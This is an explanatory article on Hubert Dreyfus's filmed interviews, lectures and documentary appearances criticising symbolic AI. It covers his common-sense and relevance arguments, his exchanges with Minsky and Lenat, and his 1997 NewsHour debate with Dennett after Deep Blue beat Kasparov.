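# Hubert Dreyfus's interviews and documentary appearances on artificial intelligence

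## Who was Hubert Dreyfus, and where did he speak publicly about AI?

Hubert Dreyfus (1929–2017) was an American philosopher who taught at the University of California, Berkeley, for almost half a century. Philosophers knew him mainly for explaining the German thinker Martin Heidegger to English-speaking readers, while the wider public knew him as a critic of artificial intelligence. From 1965 on, he argued that computers following explicit rules would not reach human intelligence. He made this case in books, public lectures, filmed interviews and a documentary, and on television.

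Dreyfus came to AI through his students. He arrived at Harvard from Terre Haute, Indiana, in 1947, wrote an undergraduate thesis on the philosophy of physics, and later spent several fellowship years in Europe, where he met Heidegger, Jean-Paul Sartre and Maurice Merleau-Ponty. His former student Sean Kelly writes in the Harvard Department of Philosophy's *In Memoriam* (2017) that the meetings disappointed him. Merleau-Ponty would not discuss his early or current work and preferred academic gossip. Their books impressed Dreyfus more. He began teaching at MIT in 1960. According to Brey's *Hubert Dreyfus* (2001), students there told him that the computer had made his courses on knowledge and perception obsolete, and that Marvin Minsky's AI laboratory was on the way to a machine that could know and perceive by itself. Rose's magazine profile, *The Black Knight of A.I* (1985), explains that this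 bothered Dreyfus because, if the AI researchers were right, his school of philosophy was wrong.

His younger brother Stuart was a computer specialist at the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization, and through him RAND hired Dreyfus to assess the AI work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. Expectations for AI were high, and in 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years computers would do any task a human could. Dreyfus finished a hostile report, "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", in 1964, and RAND released it the next year over Newell and Simon's objections. He argued that AI, like alchemy, had early successes that hid a mistake in its basic direction. Stuart made the point by saying that the first monkey to climb a tree might as well claim progress towards flight to the moon. Objections from MIT's AI researchers helped to delay Dreyfus's tenure there, but he eventually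 received it, and he moved to Berkeley in 1968.

Dreyfus turned the RAND paper into a general critique in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), which Simon dismissed as "garbage", and published a revised edition in 1979. *Mind Over Machine* (1986), written with his brother Stuart, described five stages of acquiring a skill, from the novice who follows rules to the expert who no longer needs them. The brothers had developed this account under an Air Force contract, from interviews with fighter pilots and data on chess players. In 1992 Dreyfus reissued the first book in revised form as *What Computers Still Can't Do*, using the new title to claim that the past twenty years had vindicated him.

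### The terms he used

Symbolic AI stores knowledge as explicit symbols and reasons over them with programmed rules. Given "Rex is a dog" and "all dogs are mammals", such a program can produce "Rex is a mammal". As Brey explains, it does this from the form of the symbols alone, so it doesn't need to understand what a dog is.

Brey sets out three assumptions that Dreyfus found in this work. The psychological assumption is that people think by manipulating symbols under rules. The epistemological assumption is weaker. It holds that everything people understand can be written down as rules that apply regardless of context, even if nobody has those rules in their head. The ontological assumption is that the world consists of separate, definite elements, as it must for such rules to describe it. Minsky and others did not claim to copy human thought processes, so evidence against the psychological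 assumption would not have refuted their project. Dreyfus also had to argue against the epistemological assumption, by showing that nobody could write the rules.

A neural network is a program of many simple connected units that learns from examples instead of following explicit rules. An early one at Carnegie Mellon University learned to steer a vehicle from examples of human driving. In a joint essay, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus described neural networks and symbolic AI as rival visions of what a computer could be. Symbolic AI researchers modelled intelligence on problem solving and relied on logic, while researchers who modelled the brain started from learning and relied on statistics. Hubert Dreyfus's central objection was to symbolic AI specifically, which summaries of his views often leave out.

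The common-sense knowledge problem is the difficulty of giving a computer the everyday understanding that people use without stating it. Anyone who hears that a glass fell on a stone floor expects splinters and knows they could cut bare feet, but a symbolic program has only what its programmers wrote down. Rose's example is SHRDLU, an MIT program that kept track of toy blocks. It could reason, converse and even learn a new shape within its blocks world, but it failed outside it. Researchers of that generation had hoped to extend such programs step by step to the whole world, but they were unable to do so.

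More facts would not obviously help, because a program must also pick out the ones that matter in the situation at hand. Dreyfus called this relevance. *Dreyfus Class Presentation* (1998), the University of Houston's notes from a class he gave in January 1998, records his argument against adding rules for relevance, which he took from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A rule for recognizing plants mentions leaves, bark, green and oval, so it requires further rules for recognizing those. The series has to stop at things people recognize without a rule, and if they can recognize leaves that way, they may recognize plants that way too.

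Dreyfus claimed that having a body with needs and skills shapes what people understand, an idea known as embodiment. On The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer, an American television news programme, he gave the simple examples that people move forward more easily than backward and have to get past obstacles to reach a goal. People can state these things as facts, but Dreyfus argued that they understand them by being the kind of creature they are, and that this understanding lets them see which facts are relevant.

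Dreyfus drew on phenomenology, a school of philosophy that starts from a careful description of experience, and chiefly on Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty. *Hubert L Dreyfus (1927-2017)* (2017), an obituary in Prospect whose headline gets his birth year wrong, uses the example of dribbling a basketball. A beginner may need rules, but a good player has none in mind, and thinking about them spoils the dribble. Dreyfus called such action, done well without deliberation, "skilled coping". His description is hard to dispute as an account of how skill feels, but his opponents pressed the question of whether something in the brain applies rules without the player's awareness.

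### The interviews

Dreyfus gave more than 80 interviews to make philosophical ideas accessible to a broad, educated public, according to Hans Sluga, who had the office across the hall at Berkeley and wrote the University of California Academic Senate's *In Memoriam*. Sluga does not break the figure down by subject, so it should not be read as a count of interviews about computers.

Much of the traceable material is about European philosophy and literature. In 1987 Dreyfus appeared on *The Great Philosophers*, a BBC television series in which the broadcaster Bryan Magee discussed the history of philosophy with one guest at a time. They discussed Edmund Husserl (the founder of phenomenology), Heidegger and modern existentialism. Dreyfus described visiting Heidegger and finding a German translation of Sartre's *Being and Nothingness* on the desk. Heidegger called it "Dreck" (muck), which Dreyfus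 thought was strong but accurate. In his view, Sartre had gone back to starting from the individual conscious subject, an approach philosophy owed to Descartes and Heidegger was trying to free it from. The anecdote has some bearing on AI, since Dreyfus argued that symbolic AI also inherited from Descartes the idea of a mind that represents the world to itself and then works out what to do. The interview is a good source for the philosophy behind his case against AI, but it does not replace his direct statements of that case.

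The 1996 printed interview *Becoming Skilled in Doing What's Appropriate* deals mainly with ethical expertise. After Dreyfus and Kelly published *All Things Shining* (2011), a book on meaning in a secular age, Dreyfus talked about it on the radio, in KQED's *'All Things Shining'* and Philosophy Talk's *Nihilism and Meaning*. He also lectured on computers to general audiences from at least November 1978, when he gave a talk titled *Decision Making* at Iowa State University.

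### The recordings on AI

The core filmed record of Dreyfus on AI consists of six productions, two of which lack a firm date. Thinking Allowed's *Mind Over Machine* is a half-hour television interview that its distributor lists without a year. The listing describes Dreyfus as co-author of the book *Mind Over Machine* (1986) and does not mention his retitled book of 1992. The interview therefore probably dates from the late 1980s or very early 1990s, assuming someone wrote the description when the programme was new.

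Dreyfus's conversation with Robert Lawrence Kuhn for the American series Closer to Truth is also undated. The series' tribute episode, *Being in the World*, places it only "a few years" before Dreyfus's death in April 2017, and CUNY TV's listing for the episode gives no air date. A ten-minute clip on AI came out on 18 May 2022, and Mind Matters (2023) printed part of the transcript the following January. Those dates could suggest that Dreyfus was commenting on the AI of 2022, but he had died five years before the clip came out.

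*The Machine That Changed the World* was a five-part history of computing by the Boston station WGBH (now GBH) and the BBC. It aired in Britain in 1991 as *The Dream Machine*, with different narration, content and editing. Dreyfus appears in the fourth episode, according to the list of interviewees in Foro Histórico COIT's *The Machine That Changed the World*, a summary on a Spanish engineering-history site. TheTVDB's *The Thinking Machine* (2010), a television database entry, dates the episode's broadcast on the American network PBS to 27 April 1992. GBH's archive entry, *The Machine That Changed The World* (1992), gives a date of 3 March and a length of 34 minutes, but it describes a press reel, not the broadcast.

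Harry Kreisler, who hosted Conversations with History at Berkeley, interviewed Dreyfus twice. They discussed AI in the first interview, in November 2005. The second, UCTV's *Searching for Meaning in a Secular Age with Hubert Dreyfus* (2011), runs 57 minutes, also features Kelly, and is about *All Things Shining*.

*Being in the World* is a feature documentary by Tao Ruspoli, who had studied under Dreyfus and went back to visit him ten years after graduating. The distributor, Alive Mind Cinema, lists it at 81 minutes (*Being in the World*, 2010), while the Brooklyn Film Festival, where it won the Audience Award, lists it at 77 (*Being in the World*, 2010).

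| Programme | Date | Format | Length | Others taking part | Recording or transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Allowed, "Mind Over Machine" | No date found; probably 1986–1992 | Television interview | 27 min | Jeffrey Mishlove (host) | Recording available from the distributor |
| The Machine That Changed the World, episode 4, "The Thinking Machine" | Britain 1991; US 27 April 1992 | Edited documentary | 55 min (US version) | Marvin Minsky, Edward Feigenbaum, Hans Moravec, Doug Lenat, Dean Pomerleau, Terrence Sejnowski | GBH takes requests for research access to series material; no full transcript found |
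| The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer | 12 May 1997 | Studio discussion | Whole programme 59 min; segment length not listed | Margaret Warner (moderator), Daniel Dennett, Frederic Friedel | Recording and transcript in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting |
| Conversations with History | November 2005 | Long interview | Not established | Harry Kreisler (host) | Transcript online at Berkeley |
| Being in the World | 2010 | Documentary film | 81 min (77 in the festival listing) | Tao Ruspoli (director), Taylor Carman, Charles Taylor, Leah Chase and others | On sale from the distributor |
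| Closer to Truth | A few years before 2017; exact date not found | Interview, also released in clips | AI clip 10 min | Robert Lawrence Kuhn (host) | Clip, with a partial transcript |

### What edited television can show

These recordings are good evidence of what Dreyfus was willing to say to people who had not read him, and of which examples he thought would persuade them. The NewsHour discussion also shows him answering an opponent without time to prepare. The recordings are much weaker evidence about anything he seems to leave out.

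The 1992 episode had seven interviewees and ran for 55 minutes, so equal shares would give each of them less than eight minutes, even before allowing for narration and archive film. The producers recorded far more than they could use. Their raw footage of the software pioneer Ted Nelson for the same series, GBH's *Interview with Ted Nelson, 1990* (1990), runs to almost two hours, about twice the length of a finished episode. The equivalent footage of Dreyfus, if it survives, has not turned up. If a qualification is missing from the broadcast, viewers cannot tell from the programme whether Dreyfus never made it or an editor removed it. They also cannot assume that he was replying to the person who speaks just before him, since the producers chose the order.

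Closer to Truth edits its material by theme. It used Dreyfus again in an episode on how to think about God's existence, which a viewer could watch without learning that he ever discussed computers. The NewsHour segment's weakness is its lack of time. Warner asked Dreyfus for his last answer with "just a few seconds" left, and he used them to add a restriction that changes the scope of his claim.

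Marketing can distort Dreyfus's views as much as editing can. The distributor of Thinking Allowed advertises his interview as presenting the view that computers will "never" replicate human intuition and perception. But on the NewsHour, Dreyfus confined his prediction to symbolic programs and left open the possibility that a machine imitating the brain might be intelligent. Even full transcripts can contain errors. The NewsHour transcript has Dennett crediting the chess computer Deep Blue with "parroting" its opponent's threats, where he almost certainly said "parrying", and it turns one of Dreyfus's sentences about context-free features into nonsense. His books and papers remain a better guide to his exact position on technical points.

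## How did he explain the case against symbolic AI to viewers?

Dreyfus often began with a story from his years at MIT. People from the AI laboratory came to his class and told him that philosophers had spent 2,000 years failing to understand the mind, and that the laboratory was now succeeding. He then went to RAND, read what Newell and Simon were writing, and concluded that their programs rested on a theory of mind that philosophers had already tried without success.

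The details of the story vary between tellings. In the Closer to Truth interview, as excerpted in Mind Matters' *If Consciousness Is Not Physical, How Can an AI Duplicate It?*, "the AI people" come to Dreyfus's class. In Rose's 1985 profile, the visitors are students of his who also studied with Minsky, and Brey also describes them as students. In a written version hosted by the text-to-speech site Woord, students from the laboratory come to his Heidegger course and tell philosophers that they had been sitting in their armchairs for over 2,000 years. In 2005, Dreyfus told the blog Full-Tilt Boogie that the visitors had dismissed Plato, Kant and Descartes as "all just talk" and called themselves empirical. That version also appears in the New York Times obituary, which Speranza (2017) reposted in *Herbert Paul Grice and Hubert Lederer Dreyfus*.

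Dreyfus indicated that he was paraphrasing, with "more or less" in 2005 and "in effect" in the written version, so these speeches are not a record of what any student said. Rose's account, the earliest, does not mention the 2,000 years, but Rose was summarizing and may have left them out.

He was also imprecise about dates. He told Kuhn that he was at RAND in 1965, but the written version has 1963. In a recorded interview replayed on At World's End's podcast *The Life and Death of Hubert Dreyfus*, he says "62 or something". *What ChatGPT still can't do (but we might do with it)* puts the stay in the summer of 1964, when he had just filed his dissertation, and gives its length as three months. RAND released his paper in 1965, the year he gave Kuhn. He also admits in the podcast recording that he did not really know about computers when he took on the book that became *What Computers Can't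 Do*, and that he assumed somebody would tell him.

### The inherited theory

Dreyfus told Kuhn that philosophers since Descartes had pictured the mind as a store of elementary ideas. In this picture, rules combine the ideas into inner representations of the world, and people act intelligently by drawing inferences from those representations. A symbolic program uses symbols in place of the ideas and programmed rules to draw the inferences.

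Dreyfus gave a longer account of symbolic AI's philosophical origins to a class in Houston in January 1998, according to the University of Houston notes. Thomas Hobbes held that thinking is calculation. Leibniz wanted to represent every concept by a number, so that reasoning would become arithmetic, and Kant treated concepts as rules. Husserl found that such rules need further rules to govern them. On Husserl's view, having the concept of an eraser means grasping all the features an eraser could have from any viewpoint, including those that are merely typical. Dreyfus said that Minsky had used exactly this idea in his "frames", data structures that list what is essential and what is usual about an object or occasion.

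Dreyfus called the theory AI researchers had inherited a "lemon", both with Rose in 1985 and with Kuhn decades later. As proof that the theory had already failed, he told Kuhn that Wittgenstein was destroying it just as AI researchers took it up. He called Wittgenstein's book the "Logical Investigations" and dated it to about 1957, but he meant *Philosophical Investigations*, published in 1953, two years after Wittgenstein's death. *Logical Investigations* is a book by Husserl, the subject of Dreyfus's dissertation, which may explain the slip. The correct date means the two events didn't coincide, but it helps his argument, because Wittgenstein's criticism had been in print for two years by 1955, when, as Dreyfus and Dreyfus recount, Newell and Simon had settled on the computer as a manipulator of symbols.

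As part of that criticism, Dreyfus taught in Houston that the world has no elements that are simple in themselves. People divide a chair into different parts depending on whether they are buying it, painting it or shipping it. No rule defines what counts as a chair, either. A beanbag chair has no legs or back, and people sit on bicycle seats, which aren't chairs.

A research programme can succeed even if it descends from a failed philosophy, and AI researchers thought they had something their supposed predecessors lacked. Roger Schank, who worked on language programs at Yale, agreed with Rose that the questions were philosophical, but said that the computer let researchers test their answers. Philosophers had offered general remarks but no procedure that anyone could run. In a 1990 interview in the WGBH archive, Minsky called all of philosophy "simply bad psychology", because before 1950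 nobody had a way to describe a process with a million parts. If Schank and Minsky were right, AI was the first proper test of the old theory, and 2,000 years of failure was weak evidence against it. Dreyfus therefore needed to show why programs built on the theory would fail, and he pointed to what experts do and what every child knows.

### Why experts cannot supply the rules

On *Thinking Allowed*, he discussed expertise and intuition. The distributor's claim that computers will never replicate intuition had a basis in Dreyfus's writing. In a 1984 magazine article, which Fort Freedom's *Mindless Machines* reproduces, he and Stuart wrote that most expertise depends on human qualities that "can never be mimicked by a machine". The book they were writing when Rose profiled him described intuition as a response learned from past experience, the kind people use to spot a friend in a crowd.

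Dreyfus took the five stages of skill from *Mind Over Machine* to a general audience in *Why Symbolic AI Failed* (1998), a public lecture he gave in Houston the day after the class. He used learning to drive as an example:

- A novice shifts gear when the speedometer reads 10.
- An advanced beginner shifts when the engine sounds strained, which is harder to define.
- A competent driver chooses a goal, and the goal settles what matters. On an off-ramp the road surface does and the passengers' comfort doesn't.
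- A proficient driver feels at once that the car is going too fast, and then reasons about what to do.
- An expert acts without reasoning it out.

Dreyfus used this to explain the limits of expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from specialists in a narrow field. When a programmer asks for rules, the specialist no longer uses any, so he gives the ones he learned as a beginner, and the program performs like a beginner. Dreyfus conceded that two such systems worked: MYCIN, which diagnosed blood diseases, and DENDRAL, which analysed spectrographic data. He said they succeeded because their fields were so closed that they didn't need common sense. This concession is hard to reconcile with his theory, which predicts poor performance wherever the rules come from experts, even in closed fields.

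Dreyfus cited Arthur Samuel's checkers player as a program that had stalled. He said that after 35 years of work on its rules, it could challenge a good amateur but could not match an expert. A board game was a risky example by then, because Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion eight months earlier, though mainly by search.

Dreyfus said that a grandmaster can still play good chess while doing mathematics, and took this as evidence that experts do not reason their way to a move. It supports the idea that experts choose moves largely by recognition, but it doesn't show that they rely on recognition alone. Stuart Dreyfus and Rousse (2018) quote the critic they are replying to, who finds the brothers' account plausible in principle but inconsistent with the data because it denies that experts search or analyse at all.

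### Jack's second kite

To illustrate common sense, Dreyfus used a children's story from the work of Eugene Charniak, who wanted a program to answer questions about such stories as well as a four-year-old can. In the story, Penny and Janet go to the store to get presents for Jack's birthday. Janet decides on a kite, but Penny tells her not to get it because Jack already has one, and adds, "He will make you take it back."

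Most of what a listener understands is missing from the text. Nobody says that the presents are for Jack, or that the kite would be one of them. A programmer can supply these particular facts with a birthday-party frame, which includes the rules that guests give presents to the person whose birthday it is and that people usually buy presents in stores.

A four-year-old knows that "it" means the new kite, which Janet would have to return. By the usual rule of grammar, though, "it" refers to the kite mentioned last, the one Jack already owns. To interpret the word correctly, the program needs another piece of knowledge, perhaps that people do not want two of the same thing.

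Dreyfus first asked where a programmer should store that rule, since it doesn't belong specifically with birthdays, household objects or gifts. His bigger complaint was that the rule is false. People are glad to have a second dollar bill, marble or cookie, so the programmer must add exceptions for these. But somebody may already have too many marbles, and one giant cookie may be enough for anyone, so the exceptions need exceptions. The Cookie Monster, however, would want the second giant cookie as well. Each repair requires knowledge of a new subject, such as collecting, appetite or a television puppet, and the programmer can't predict from the story of Jack and Janet which subject will come next.

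Dreyfus objected to giving a computer every fact because a bigger store makes it harder to find the facts that matter. In the Houston class, he gave the example of a horse race. Anyone judging a jockey's chances looks at past results and ignores the plants growing by the track. But if the jockey has an allergy and the plant is goldenrod, those two facts together may decide the race, though neither matters alone.

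A program with 100,000 facts has about five billion pairs of facts that might matter together, and one with ten million has about 50 trillion. (These figures are not from the lecture.) A sensibly designed program would not check every pair. Frames reduce the work by grouping facts that usually go together, which goldenrod and jockeys do not. Rules about relevance might help, but the program would then need a way to pick out the relevant rules.

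Dreyfus thought that children avoid the problem because their common sense is a skill. They learn about water by splashing and pouring it until they have met 10,000 typical cases, by his figure, and they never need a theory of water. The kite example is strong evidence that everyday knowledge is hard to reduce to tidy rules, but it does not establish that a machine could acquire such knowledge only as a child does.

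### On screen with the people he criticized

"The Thinking Machine", the 1992 episode of *The Machine That Changed the World*, presented this dispute to television viewers. According to the running order from Foro Histórico COIT, the episode first covers a program for first-year calculus, a block-stacking program without common sense, early robots and the attempt to translate Russian by computer. It introduces Dreyfus's criticism and *What Computers Can't Do* when the future of AI looks bleak, then moves on to SHRDLU, expert systems, frames, Cyc and neural networks.

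Dreyfus was the only one of the seven interviewees who did not build AI systems or robots. Minsky had helped found the field at MIT, Edward Feigenbaum had promoted expert systems, and Hans Moravec worked on robots. Doug Lenat ran Cyc, a project to write down common sense. Dean Pomerleau had trained a network to steer a vehicle, and Terrence Sejnowski had worked on NETtalk, which learned to pronounce written English.

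The order credits Dreyfus with seeing why the early programs stalled, but it also presents his critique as a problem that later researchers set out to solve. It isn't strictly chronological, because SHRDLU was running before his book came out. Viewers could easily take expert systems, Cyc and neural networks as successive answers to his critique. He thought that expert systems and Cyc repeated the original mistake, and that his central objection didn't apply to neural networks.

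### How many facts would be enough?

Minsky's 1990 interview, evidently filmed for the same series, shows how much he and Dreyfus agreed on. Minsky recalled that a calculus program of about a hundred rules had earned an A on an MIT exam, but said that no machine could follow a simple children's story. He and his colleagues had been surprised to find that things people consider hard were easy to program, while things every child does were very hard.

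Unlike Dreyfus, Minsky thought the task of giving a machine everyday knowledge was finite. In one interview he guessed that a machine might need 100,000 pieces of knowledge to begin talking to a small child, and that the knowledge everybody shares might come to ten million pieces. He also warned that any total depends on what counts as one piece. His two estimates help explain a discrepancy in Dreyfus's accounts. In Houston, Dreyfus said that Minsky had once asked for about 100,000 facts, but he told Kuhn "a few million more".

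Minsky did not think quantity alone would be enough. He believed that people understand ordinary situations by using many kinds of representation at once, and that his colleagues were wasting their time looking for the single best one. He proposed building programs with several representations and "managers" to choose between them, and complained that nobody was working on it. Dreyfus liked to cite Minsky's remark about the state of the field. He told Kuhn that Minsky had called AI brain dead since the early 1970s, and took this as an admission that the field had failed to solve the common-sense problem. But in 1990, at least, Minsky blamed his colleagues' choice of method and said he did not think the problems were unsolvable.

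Dreyfus and Minsky disagreed most sharply over what it takes to have knowledge. Without naming Dreyfus, Minsky answered critics who said that the brain is inseparable from the body and the world. He said that a body is convenient for learning, but that a machine given the same knowledge directly by a programmer would understand just as well. A person who becomes paralysed still understands the world. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks understanding needs a working body at every moment, but a weaker one to Dreyfus, because the paralysed person acquired the skills behind that understanding with a body, and Dreyfus denied that a programmer could write such skills down.

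Lenat tried to write down common-sense knowledge. He founded Cyc in 1984, according to Voices in AI, and the documentary presents it as a ten-year project. A profile titled *Doug Lenat* quotes him on taking a 2 to 10 percent chance of dramatically changing how the world works. He later said Cyc would underlie almost every application people run, according to Stanford Magazine. In the same article, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson said that most researchers were attacking common sense piece by piece, and that he knew of nobody but Lenat who was trying to master all of it.

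Minsky admired the Cyc project and wished there were ten more like it, but he thought its inability to learn was a crippling defect. Dreyfus likewise told Kuhn that AI lacked the ability to learn. In the Houston class, he said that Lenat had tried to solve the relevance problem by writing explicit rules, and that the effort had failed after more than 1,000 of them. This is an opponent's account, and Lenat did not give up.

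By 2001 Cyc had taken some 500 person-years of work and $50 million. Lenat was still defending it after almost four decades, in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Douglas Lenat*, but when he died in 2023 it had not become the foundation of everyday software. This result counts heavily against the view that the remaining work was mostly typing in more facts. It does not prove that nobody could ever encode common sense by hand, since Lenat had given himself at best one chance in ten. Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher and so not a neutral judge, called Cyc "the most notorious failure in the history of AI". *One Genius' Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016), which quotes him, appeared a week after AlphaGo, a Google program that used neural networks, had beaten one of the world's best Go players.

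## What did he say when Deep Blue beat Kasparov?

On 11 May 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in the last game of a six-game rematch. Kasparov had won their first match in Philadelphia the year before. On the evening of 12 May, The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer brought together Dreyfus, the Tufts philosopher Daniel Dennett, and Frederic Friedel, Kasparov's technical adviser.

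Margaret Warner, the moderator, first asked Friedel why Kasparov had lost. Friedel blamed the pressure and, above all, the second game, which Kasparov had resigned in a position he could have drawn. Kasparov had assumed that a computer playing so well must have calculated everything. Twenty grandmasters in the hall also missed the draw, and Kasparov's side found it only in the early hours, with a computer's help.

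*Newsweek* had called the match "the brain's last stand". Dreyfus called that hype. He granted that Deep Blue was a significant achievement in rapid calculation, but denied that it had any bearing on whether computers would become intelligent in the way people are. His argument runs as follows:

1. Chess is a formal domain. Its rules fix every possible move, and it has no connection with the rest of human life.
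2. In a formal domain, a fast enough computer can find winning moves by brute-force search, without understanding anything.
3. Everyday life is not a formal domain. Nobody can list all the possibilities, so people have to see what is relevant.
4. Winning at chess is therefore no evidence that a computer can deal with everyday life.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it only removes one reason for optimism about AI and doesn't supply a reason for pessimism. Dreyfus based his pessimism on computers' past performance, saying they had always behaved "miserably" where relevance and meaning mattered.

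The second premise oversimplifies how Deep Blue worked. Dreyfus said that a computer could "in principle" exhaust the possibilities of chess. No computer can do so in practice. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated in 1950 that there are at least 10^120 possible games. Deep Blue looked only a limited number of moves ahead and concentrated on promising lines. It also stored 700,000 games played by grandmasters, as Wayne Martin and Deidre Williams explain in *What ChatGPT still can't do (but we might do with it)*. When a position had come up before, the program favoured moves that strong players had won with, and sometimes it played such a move without searching. So Deep Blue used the judgement of human experts, although no expert had to turn that judgement into rules.

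Warner asked whether people just did not yet understand their own thinking. Dreyfus answered that the difficulty went deeper than that, and talked about embodiment. Besides his examples about movement and obstacles, he mentioned emotion, such as the anger people feel when insulted. He held that nobody could state everything of this kind as facts.

This supports the third premise by explaining why a list of everyday facts would never be complete, but it doesn't show that a machine would have to find relevance in the human way. The philosopher Bernard Williams had made a similar objection in his review of *What Computers Can't Do* in The New York Review of Books in November 1973. He wrote that the experience of a problem suddenly falling into place may help people solve it, but that there was little reason to think a machine needed that experience.

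### Dennett's replies

Dennett said that it was time for the sceptics to start moving the goalposts, and that Dreyfus was doing so. He thought that people speak of "intuition" when they don't know how something is done, and that Deep Blue's intuitive powers would impress everyone if nobody knew how it worked. He said that nobody knew much about how people manage in the informal world, but that once researchers learned more, they could probably reproduce that in a computer too. Until then, he said, "we just have to wait and see".

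Dennett had defended this attitude at length in his 1988 paper *When Philosophers Encounter Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that philosophers often mistake a failure of imagination for a proof of impossibility, and that AI researchers had a better test: "Build it and see." He was criticizing Hilary Putnam, and his view of relevance was closer to Dreyfus's than the broadcast suggests. He described the frame problem as the difficulty of bringing the right piece of knowledge to bear in time. He called it AI's best contribution to philosophy and considered it unsolved.

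Dennett wrote about the match again ten years later in MIT Technology Review's *higher games* (2007). In a passage reproduced in Boing Boing's *Daniel Dennett on chess, Kasparov, and Deep Blue* (2007), he wrote that, as far as anyone knew, Kasparov's brain was also a "massively parallel search engine" that was very good at ignoring unlikely moves. Dreyfus could not refute this by describing how expert play feels, but Kasparov's skill does not show that his brain was searching.

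Friedel reported that Kasparov had felt the computer forming plans and trying to trick him. He said that when a player is hidden behind a curtain, people call the play intelligent if the curtain opens on a human and "number crunching" if it opens on a box. For Kasparov, only the performance counted. Dennett agreed, and said that Deep Blue was certainly capable of trying to trick its opponent. Dreyfus thought Deep Blue was just using brute force, but he accepted performance as the test, provided it was in the everyday world. He therefore could no longer dismiss a machine that coped with everyday life on the ground that it felt nothing.

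Dennett conceded in return that chess programs were a sideline, largely for the reasons Dreyfus gave, and that real intelligence needed a body. He was working with Rodney Brooks at MIT on a humanoid robot called Cog. He challenged Dreyfus to name a few tasks that Cog could never do, and to promise not to complain afterwards that it had done them in the wrong style. The two debated at greater length in *Did Deep Blue's Win over Kasparov Prove That Artificial Intelligence Has Succeeded?* (Dennett and Dreyfus, 2005), which runs to fifteen pages.

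### Had Dreyfus said that computers could not play chess?

Dennett also claimed on air that Dreyfus had been sure thirty years earlier that no machine could ever play chess, and had said so in his book. Dreyfus had brought a quotation from 1965, in which he wrote that no computer could yet play even amateur chess. That was a description of the field at the time. He added that he had always said chess was a formal game that computers could in principle play at world-champion level.

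The 1965 RAND paper supports him on the principle. It states that a digital computer can in principle solve any problem with explicit data and rules, and it counts chess as one. Martin and Williams also explain the more exaggerated story that Dreyfus said no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old at chess. He had only reported, correctly, that a ten-year-old novice beat an early program in October 1960.

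But in the same paper, Dreyfus was much more pessimistic about practice. He divided intelligent activity into four areas and argued that programmers could handle only two of them. He put chess in one of the other two and listed it in a table of "uncomputable games". Significant developments in those areas, he wrote, "must await computers of an entirely different sort", for which the brain was the only existing model. Deep Blue was an ordinary digital computer in this sense, so he was wrong about chess. He didn't mention this forecast in his answer on television.

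The MIT researcher Seymour Papert quotes the forecast in an unfriendly draft memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies* (1968). In 1967, Papert had arranged for Dreyfus to play MacHack, a chess program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and Dreyfus lost. A computing newsletter printed the game with no comment except Dreyfus's line about amateur chess. Dreyfus complained that he had stated a fact and made no prediction.

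Papert replied that if MacHack counted as a significant development, Dreyfus's way of finding the limits of computers had already failed. If it didn't count, the limits lay beyond the ability of most human players, and researchers could achieve a great deal before reaching them. Dreyfus had also placed checkers, but not chess, in a programmable area, and Papert disputed this distinction. A chess position offers about 30 legal moves on average and a checkers position about seven, so looking six moves ahead means 729 million sequences in chess and about 118,000 in checkers. Papert saw this large difference as one of quantity, which faster computers could make up for, and Deep Blue bore him out.

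By the 1970s Dreyfus was putting the emphasis elsewhere. The 1972 book told the story of the ten-year-old again and admitted the defeat by MacHack, "a trifle gracelessly" in Bernard Williams's opinion. In a letter to The New York Review of Books in June 1974, Dreyfus denied that he had ever offered a proof of impossibility, and explained the book by its "distinction between game and real life". In checkers only the colour and position of the pieces matter, never their size or temperature, while almost anything a person knows might help to interpret some sentence. (The letter has computers playing checkers "at master level", which conflicts with his later verdict on Samuel's program.)

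The main argument of the broadcast was therefore at least 23 years old, and Dreyfus had not invented it to explain away Deep Blue. Dennett's complaint does hold for chess, because Dreyfus had once grouped chess with activities that needed human ways of thinking and now compared it to arithmetic. Dennett still repeated the simpler version of the story on the BBC a few weeks before Dreyfus died, though he credited Dreyfus with making testable claims.

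### The answer in the last few seconds

Near the end of the segment, Warner asked Dreyfus for two tasks that Cog would never manage. Dreyfus named one, saying that Cog would not be able to understand natural language if its builders programmed it as a "symbolic rule-using robot". But he saw no reason why a computer simulating the brain's neurons would not be intelligent.

His first statement is a prediction about symbolic AI, while in the second he said only that he knew of no obstacle to building such a machine, not that anyone would build one.

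Dreyfus chose language because understanding it depends on common-sense knowledge. In *Why we do not have to worry about speaking the language of the computer* (1998), he adapted an example from the machine-translation researcher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Little John is playing on the floor beside his pen and drawing with a red pen. When he has finished, he looks for his toy box and finds it inside the pen. The surrounding words suggest both meanings of "pen", so a program can't choose between them by looking for nearby words like "toy". Knowing the usual sizes of boxes and pens isn't enough either, because in a James Bond film the box might be inside the writing pen.

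In that article Dreyfus called conversation with computers "not in principle impossible", but doubted that current techniques would ever come close. He expected users to keep learning whatever restricted vocabulary a program accepted. They might even have to write their cheques in a machine-readable script, since computers could not read handwriting.

Dreyfus had already made an exception for brain-like machines in a 1967 article. He denied arguing that no computer could be intelligent, since the brain was an information-processing device and plainly produced intelligent behaviour. At that time he still excluded all digital computers. By 1997 he excluded only those that manipulated symbols, which left open the possibility of intelligence in a digital computer that simulated neurons.

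In 1973, Bernard Williams asked Dreyfus why engineers who understood an artificial organism well enough to build it couldn't also model it on a digital machine. The philosopher John Haugeland answered in the 1974 correspondence that the brain might have no separate working parts to model. On the NewsHour, Dreyfus did not use that defence and conceded most of Williams's point.

### Language models and the 1997 prediction

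Today's language models converse, translate and answer questions in ordinary language, and they handle passages like the one about Little John with little difficulty. They are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text, without hand-written rules about pens, so their success does not contradict Dreyfus's prediction about a rule-using robot. It doesn't confirm his remark about brains either, because the networks do not simulate a brain and their units are only loosely inspired by neurons.

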